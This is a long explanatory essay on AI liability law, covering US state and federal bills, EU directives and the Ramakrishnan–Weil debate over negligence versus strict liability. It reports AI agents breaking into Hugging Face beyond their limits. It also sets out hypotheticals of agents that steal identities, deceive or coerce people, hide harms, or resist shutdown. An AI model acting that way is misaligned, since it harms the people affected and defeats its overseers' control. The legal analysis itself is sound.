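Illinois considered weakening the standard in SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them "intentionally or recklessly". A developer would qualify for this protection by publishing both a safety protocol and a transparency report, by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The law would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

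The liability shield covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). It included disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Under those thresholds, a developer whose carelessness killed 99 people would have had to compensate their families, but one whose carelessness killed 100 would have owed nothing. The bill would therefore have removed the incentive to prevent the most harmful accidents. When Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, it set aside $560 million for the victims of each accident, but the summary of SB 3444 mentions no such fund.

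Requiring recklessness would also have given developers a reason to avoid studying their worst risks, because a developer unaware of a risk would have been harder to sue. The duty to publish a safety protocol might still have forced them to do some of that work.

OpenAI initially backed the bill, saying the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, but it later changed its position. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that recklessness was an unusually low standard for a highly dangerous activity, and Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

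In April Anthropic was supporting a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents. It would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. For catastrophes, it would rely on disclosure and leave negligence law unchanged.

### The White House prefers lawsuits

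The Trump administration has resisted new AI rules partly by arguing that liability is enough to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has gone further, saying the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland.

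Gaps in existing law are one problem with this position. Weil told Bloomberg that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Hacking law requires intent, and a negligence claim fails if the developer was reasonably careful. It is also unclear how courts would divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the business that used it.

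Most negligence law is state law, and some Republicans want Congress to override state laws on AI. A federal statute that did so too broadly could rule out the lawsuits the White House is relying on. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would override state AI laws but also create a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, also combined a duty to prevent foreseeable harm with limits on state regulation. Its savings clause might leave states' general consumer protection laws largely intact, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

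The administration has relied on direct instructions to developers as well as lawsuits. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A developer that missed the deadline would give future claimants useful evidence.

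### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, the most detailed federal bill on AI liability. It would make a developer liable if it "failed to exercise reasonable care" in designing a product or warning about its dangers and that failure caused the harm. It would also impose strict liability for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to others, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care".

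A claimant would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk to win a design claim. This resembles assessing one precaution at a time under the Hand test. The claimant would not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The definition of design covers training data, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a model's hacking ability was not part of its design.

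The proposed AI LEAD Act would require courts to treat a product that broke an applicable safety regulation as defective with respect to the risks that regulation addressed. If the product complied, the court could take that into account but could still find it defective. Claimants at Three Mile Island faced a different rule, under which an operator that stayed within federal dose limits had not breached its duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* says the Act itself "does not prescribe certain steps" for developers, so the regulations would have to come from elsewhere.

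The bill also covers "financial or reputational injury", which negligence law usually excludes as pure economic loss. If a cyberattack by an AI agent shut down a city's power, a shopkeeper who lost a week's trade might have a claim. She would still have to show that her loss was closely enough connected to the developer's carelessness, and the judges in the Pirbright cases would have worried about how many other shopkeepers could bring similar claims.

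If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill would also let the claimant recover from the business that deployed the product, to the same extent as from the developer. Victims would be more likely to receive some compensation, and businesses would have a reason to buy from developers that could pay for their own accidents. But a hospital that had used a model sensibly might go bankrupt over a mistake it had no way of detecting. It could try to reclaim the money from the developer, but would recover little if the developer were insolvent.

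The bill is less suited to accidents during testing. A claimant who relied on a defect would have to show that it existed "at the time of sale or distribution", but a research model that escapes from a laboratory may never have been on sale. The bill lists federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue, but not companies, although its section headings refer to harm to businesses. Hugging Face might therefore have had trouble bringing a claim under it.

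### The bills that followed the Hugging Face intrusion

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the federal hacking statute so that prosecutors no longer had to prove that a developer meant its agent to break in. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Businesses and individuals who operate agents would be liable for recklessness. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported only plans to introduce it.

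The bill's provision for developers sets a negligence standard, and any frontier developer should know that its agents can hack. Liability would therefore depend almost entirely on which safeguards were reasonable, which a jury would have to decide much as it does now. The larger change is that the bill adds criminal penalties for failing to meet this standard. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. That threat could deter even a company too poor to pay damages, but prison is a severe punishment for someone who was merely careless, especially when experts disagree about what care requires.

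At a Senate hearing the day before, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University had recommended letting victims sue developers under the hacking statute. LaCasse reports that Ohm also wanted strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 7 October. Her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reports that it would also make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. That matters for catastrophes because most victims would never have used the model or agreed to its terms of service.

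The SAFE AI Act combines liability with regulation. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published it as a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues say its liability clause would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". On that description, the clause would cover an agent that broke into a company unprompted, but perhaps not a model that helped a terrorist at his request, so the terrorist's victims might still have to prove negligence. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Unlike the Senate draft of September, the SAFE AI Act would not override stronger state laws.

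### Strict liability for catastrophes only

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, has written a bill for states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would declare the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would then be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously.

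The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The bill adds up all the deaths and injuries that one developer's models cause within 12 months, so a large number of separate incidents could together count as a catastrophe. Once deaths reached 100, the bill would make even a careful developer liable, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have released a careless one from liability.

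Under the act, if one developer built a model and another modified it, a victim could recover the whole loss from either, and the developers would then divide the loss between them. Businesses that only used the model would be exempt. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would be liable even without fault for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

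According to the bill's findings, the harm could be too large for any victim or business customer to insure against. Yet the bill does not require developers to carry insurance or contribute to a fund, so it would not solve the judgment-proof problem.

### Europe drops one directive and keeps another

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of duty if a company refused, which would have reduced a developer's advantage in keeping its records secret. Once a claimant had shown fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw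 no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, and courts can order them to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely.

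The directive is less useful for catastrophes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, or loss of data they do not use for work at all. If an AI agent wrecked a company's servers, the company would have to rely on national law, usually negligence. Manufacturers can also normally escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter for behaviour no developer had seen before.

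### The measures compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except where it states an earlier date.

| Measure | Fault standard | Harm covered | Who may sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million in damage | State attorney general | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | None for harm; duty to publish and follow a safety plan | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | State attorney general | In force |
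| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | State attorney general | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Victims, under existing law | In committee in April 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care; strict liability for defective products | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Attorneys general, individuals and classes | Introduced in 2025 |
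| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable safeguards for developers; recklessness for operators | Hacking | Federal and state attorneys general | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Strict liability | Harm by AI agents | People harmed, including third parties | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability for a model's unintended actions | Harm to third parties | Presumably those harmed | Discussion draft |
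| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Strict liability | Catastrophic harm as listed above | Anyone harmed, and the state attorney general | Model bill |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Fault, with presumptions to help claimants | Harm covered by national fault law | People and companies harmed | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective products | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | Individuals | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

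## Negligence or strict liability for frontier AI: Ramakrishnan and Weil

The bills differ on whether a developer that took reasonable care should still pay for a disaster. Ketan Ramakrishnan and Gabriel Weil have worked out the opposing answers in the most detail. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, would keep negligence as the basis of liability, fix two flaws in it and add regulation. Weil would make frontier developers strictly liable and use punitive damages to charge them for catastrophes that have not happened. Each has criticised the other's position in print.

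### Accidents without a sale

Many scholars would rather treat AI models as products, but products liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something defective. Ramakrishnan points out that some of the worst AI accidents might involve no sale. A thief could steal a model from a badly secured server. A developer could lend a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking whether a criminal worked there. A developer could also give a model away, or use it only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

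Negligence can cover all of these because its duty of care does not depend on a sale. Courts sometimes refuse to hold one person liable for another's crime, but they are less likely to refuse when the criminal stole something very dangerous from that person. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that whoever keeps anthrax owes a duty of care to the people a thief might kill with it.

This is a good argument against relying on products liability alone, but a weak one against Weil's proposal, which covers training as well as release and does not depend on a sale.

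### Benefits the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose people ask a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is safe. The answers earn the developer $1 million, are worth another $10 million to the public, and do $2 million of harm because a few people use them to hurt themselves. A strictly liable developer would lose $1 million by answering, so it would train the model to refuse, and society would be $9 million worse off. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if answering was reasonable.

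Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should subsidise useful AI directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others for free. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine, because the developer would accept the grant and still train the model to refuse. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would work, and it is hard to imagine an agency setting one for every use of a general-purpose model.

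Ramakrishnan is more convincing on everyday uses. His argument is weaker for catastrophes, since little benefit is lost if a model withholds instructions for making a new pathogen. His best counterexample is hacking, where a model that finds software flaws may help defenders more than attackers. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill, avoids much of the difficulty by limiting strict liability to catastrophes, so the question about the medicine would stay under ordinary law.

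### Two gaps in negligence

Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress. Neither victim is physically hurt, and negligence law seldom recognises a duty to prevent purely economic or emotional harm. The victims may therefore have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

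He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. This would cover the fraud without letting every business near an accident sue for lost profits, the outcome that worried the judges in the Pirbright cases. If courts applied the same duty to testing, it would also help Hugging Face, because breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it.

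Weil reaches a similar idea starting from strict liability. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), he describes a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that he helped design. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities. The bill would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Under Ramakrishnan's version, the victim would still have to show that the developer had been careless.

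The other gap arises because carelessness is costly to prove. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, his parents can probably find evidence of a breach in the developer's files. But the search is slow and expensive, so they may settle for less than the claim is worth or never sue.

Ramakrishnan's solution is a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model clearly malfunctioned, that alone would be enough to put the question of breach to a jury. Courts already do something similar when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, because barrels rarely do that unless somebody has been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, much as a British employer must when prosecutors charge it with a safety offence.

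He suggests several ways to define a malfunction:

- The behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- It violates clear expectations that society has about safety.
- It goes against what the developer specifically intended, or should have intended.

The attack on Hugging Face would meet the first definition and probably the others. But not every mistake is a malfunction. A medical chatbot malfunctions if it invents plainly false information, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

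One drawback of strict liability is that claimants need less evidence, so they may uncover less about how a company behaved. Ramakrishnan expects them to keep looking for evidence of serious fault, because proving it raises the damages. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

### Judging developers as professionals

A jury in a malfunction case might still have to decide what reasonable care required. Choi's idea of judging developers by professional custom, as courts judge doctors, could help the jury. Ramakrishnan notes a similar suggestion by Chinmayi Sharma, whose article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) also proposes licensing AI engineers.

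Doctors usually find out which treatments hurt their patients, so custom is a better guide for them than for an industry that has not yet had its worst accident. Independent experts may also be scarce. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies whose conduct they would assess. A professional standard therefore looks more promising for common harms, such as bad medical advice, than for rare disasters.

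### Risks that remain after every known precaution

Weil thinks repairs like these miss the main problem. To prove breach, a claimant normally has to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so there may be no such precaution. According to his *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, current law does not count not building the system as a precaution. He expects courts to ask whether a company used established safety techniques, just as they ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth making.

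Suppose that releasing a model today carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion accident that no known technique would prevent. Waiting six months for better techniques would cost the developer $3 million and halve the chance. Waiting is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss from $10 million to $5 million. If Weil is right about negligence, the developer would owe nothing either way and would release the model now. Under strict liability it would wait, because it would have to pay for any accident.

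Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law is broader than this. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid similarly thought that it would be negligent to play cricket on a ground that could not be made safe. Ramakrishnan could not find any AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks a company that released a model despite believing this about it would risk punitive damages.

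He seems right that a jury could find the release itself negligent. But the Pennsylvania rule concerns a drug that nobody should take, while a frontier model may be useful to millions of people. A jury would have to weigh those benefits against a remote risk that experts dispute, and the claimant would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. The gap Weil describes therefore exists, but it is narrower than he suggests.

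Weil also argues that causation will be hard to prove. Even if a developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, and nobody can trace that through a model's billions of parameters. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. When a company fails to give a warning, for instance, some courts presume that the victim would have followed it. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove what a missing test would have achieved, but would still have to prove that the AI system caused the harm.

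Ramakrishnan also relies on Shavell's point that a company too poor to pay for a catastrophe may take more care under negligence than under strict liability. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion loss. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent chance of disaster, while an advanced one costs $50 million and halves that chance. The company would choose the basic programme under strict liability but the advanced one under negligence, provided a court would accept it as reasonable care.

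The example also includes a comprehensive programme that costs $200 million and cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent. The Hand test would require it, since the extra $150 million reduces the expected loss by $800 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would encourage this programme too, but the company would never spend $200 million to avoid expected damages of $50 million, which is 1 per cent of its assets. If courts accepted nothing less, the company would go back to the basic programme. For a developer this small, negligence improves safety only if courts require less than the Hand test does.

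### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation if they decided that developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The most recent version of the test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. It has two conditions:

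- The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- The activity is not in common usage.

An earlier version, from 1977, treats uncommonness as one of six factors. The others are how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, whether the activity suits its location, and how valuable it is to the community.

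An agent that escapes during testing despite every known precaution fits the first condition fairly well, provided it threatens physical harm. A terrorist's use of a model fits badly, because a terrorist taking reasonable care would not attack. Courts have refused to apply the doctrine to gun sellers for a similar reason. They also hesitate to apply it to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. The doctrine is therefore better suited to training and testing than to the release of a model that someone else misuses.

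The second condition is easier to meet for now, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to have dangerous models soon. That would weaken the case for calling the activity uncommon, and strict liability might stop applying as the danger spreads.

Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would also be difficult, because courts would have to decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously surely does, but Ramakrishnan asks whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software does too, or in simple software. He thinks a court could answer only by judging how much risk each ability creates and what justifies that risk, which is the judgment courts already make under negligence. A statute can avoid this problem by defining the harm instead of the capability, as the Future of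 Life Institute's bill does.

Other scholars are divided. Renee Henson, in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), argues that the doctrine fits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do, and Porcaro also supports applying it. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for every AI harm. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would use different rules for different kinds of harm. Weil thinks courts could extend the doctrine to AI but probably won't unless somebody persuades them that the danger is real.

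### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone would still not cover the largest losses, because a court cannot collect more than the developer and its insurers have. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of those losses before they occur. If an AI system causes a small accident, and the same failure could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

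He gives the example of an AI system recruiting volunteers for a trial of a risky drug. Honest recruitment fails, so the system deceives or coerces people into taking part, and they fall ill. The developer could not have been confident that the harm from a system willing to do this would be limited to a drug trial.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one claimant would receive:

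S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected loss from uninsurable catastrophes, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to pay for.
- EP measures how closely the claimant's kind of accident is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected harm from such accidents also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
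- EA is the average of the same measure over all payable accidents.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. The same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident, so CT is $100,000. If there is one claimant and no other kind of payable accident, EP ÷ EA is 1, and

S = $100 million × ($10 million ÷ $100,000) = $10 billion.

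The punitive damages are $100 million divided by 0.01, or $10 billion, which is a thousand times the compensation. The developer has a 1 in 100 chance of having to pay them, so its expected payment is $100 million, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

The formula rewards developers for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Halving that risk would halve N and save the developer $50 million on average. Halving only the chance of the small accident would double the award to $20 billion, so the expected punitive payment would stay at $100 million. A developer would therefore gain very little by making small warning accidents rarer without also making catastrophes rarer, unless it could eliminate the warning accidents altogether.

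Weil is inconsistent about CT, however. He defines it as expected harm, but also says that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system has done. If CT is the harm done, it would be $10 million and the award only $100 million. The developer would then expect to pay $1 million, a hundredth of the risk it created.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* gives an example with the same problem. A hundred people in a drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the AI system also creates a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil would award them a total of $2 billion in punitive damages. That covers the expected loss only if the accident in the trial was certain to happen. If the accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the award would need to be $20 billion.

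### Could anyone collect the $10 billion?

Under Weil's proposal, courts would have to stop requiring malice or recklessness for punitive damages. He said in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that courts were unlikely to do this, since they had not followed similar advice from the better-known scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. But a state legislature could remove the requirement.

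The constitutional limit is harder to avoid. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A ratio of nine would limit the punitive award in the example to $90 million. The developer would then expect to pay $900,000, less than 1 per cent of the risk.

Weil can point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on compensation of $19,000, partly because of the harm the company's scheme could have done. But the court ruled in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a global catastrophe would be outside it. Weil replies that due process is partly about fair warning, which a statute could give developers. That would help, but no statute can override a constitutional limit. Cristian Trout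 proposes a fee charged before any accident, which would avoid the problem because it is not a punishment.

The developer may also be unable to pay. Weil understands that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, the size of this one award. If the chance of the small accident were 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion, because the formula requires larger awards when warning accidents are rarer. Weil would let companies prove how much insurance they can buy, and would apply punitive damages only to risks above that level. He would also make insurance compulsory. Some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule too.

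Experts will also disagree about the probability of catastrophe. At 1 in 10 million the award would be $1 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be $100 billion. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, even an unstated one. Weil also points out that a jury knows how the system failed, while a regulator deciding beforehand does not. Finally, Weil argues that juries need not be accurate, as long as they don't consistently overestimate or underestimate the probability.

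The last reply depends on the company being able to pay every award. Suppose the correct figure is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion. The average award would be correct, but a company with $10 billion in assets would pay $2 billion or $10 billion, an average of $6 billion. Hindsight, however, could raise awards by making jurors overestimate the risk. Weil says jurors should estimate the risk as it appeared before the accident, but the drawbridge experiment suggests they would find this difficult even if a judge told them to.

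### If no warning comes first

The scheme also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. An AI system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, or hide the smaller harms it caused so well that nobody sued. Weil accepts that his proposal would not deter developers who think warning accidents are unlikely. He doubts that a catastrophe without such warnings is the most probable scenario, but says he cannot be sure.

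Weil adds that developers only need to expect such accidents for the award to deter them. If they thought one likely, they would take precautions to avoid paying, and perhaps no court would ever have to make the award. Compulsory insurance would also bring in an insurer, which might be more cautious than the developer.

The attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of warning Weil has in mind, since the agents ignored their limits but did only modest damage. It also shows that victims do not always sue after such a warning. The prospect of winning $10 billion would presumably persuade them to, though it would give one company a fortune for a risk that everyone had shared. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

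### Why developers might avoid finding out

Both proposals depend on evidence, but liability discourages developers from producing it. This is Ramakrishnan's strongest argument for regulation. Makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods are also tempted to avoid producing such evidence, but regulators can order them to test their products and report the dangers. He finds the regulation of frontier AI far too weak to require the same of its developers.

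Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. A claimant would no longer need documents to prove carelessness, but proof that a company knew of a danger would still raise punitive damages. Strict liability could also make developers more eager to hide what caused an accident.

Suppose a developer can either keep a model on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download. If it keeps the model on its servers, there is a 1 per cent chance that a criminal will use it in a $1 billion cyberattack, and victims could use the server logs to prove which model the criminal used. Publishing the model doubles the chance of an attack but leaves victims only a 1 in 10 chance of proving where the tool came from. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $10 million if it keeps the model on its servers and $2 million if it publishes it, so it has a reason to choose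 the more dangerous option. Under negligence, if keeping the model on its servers was reasonable and publishing it was not, the developer expects to pay nothing if it keeps the model and $2 million if it publishes it, so the safer option is also cheaper.

Weil's formula could add to the temptation. He wants juries to estimate N from tests of what a model can do and whether it tends to deceive people or resist being shut down. A developer that ran those tests would create evidence for a multibillion-dollar award against itself. He partly deals with this by basing N on what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, but if nobody ran a test, a claimant would still find it hard to prove what it would have shown.

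Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to make sure the tests happen, and negligence law to deal with what they miss.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, had already argued in May 2024 that tort law should fill the gap until proper regulation arrived and then support it. Given only one of the two, they would probably choose regulation. They noted that judges sometimes limit a defendant's liability just because it would be enormous, and that some harms, such as election interference, do not fit easily into a claim for injury or property damage.

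Weil answered in August 2024 that liability should be the centrepiece. He thinks the basic problem is that developers create risks they do not bear. Governments can tax carbon dioxide by the tonne, but nobody can measure AI risk that way before an accident. Harm from AI, however, will often be traceable to a particular system. Strict liability would also let developers choose their own precautions. Weil rejects the nuclear model because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make AI safe.

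The disagreement between Ramakrishnan and Weil is narrower than the terms "negligence" and "strict liability" suggest. Weil wants the law to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and to bar a developer from deploying the model if it cannot buy cover or set aside enough money. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. In practice it resembles a licence that an insurer grants. The insurer would have good reason to investigate possible losses up to its policy limit, but much less reason to investigate larger ones, which most need checking.

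Weil also accepts that lawsuits cannot address some dangers. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model caused a disaster, no court would hold Meta responsible. He therefore thinks the publication of powerful models may need direct regulation. He also wants governments to help developers defend their models against hackers working for foreign states.

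The proposals differ in how much they depend on legislators. State courts could adopt Ramakrishnan's new duty and his malfunction rule in the next suitable case, but only a legislature could create the regulator he considers essential. Weil believes courts have the power to adopt both strict liability and the punitive damages he proposes, but he prefers legislation because a court cannot announce a rule until somebody has been hurt, and developers need to know about the punitive damages before they decide what to build.
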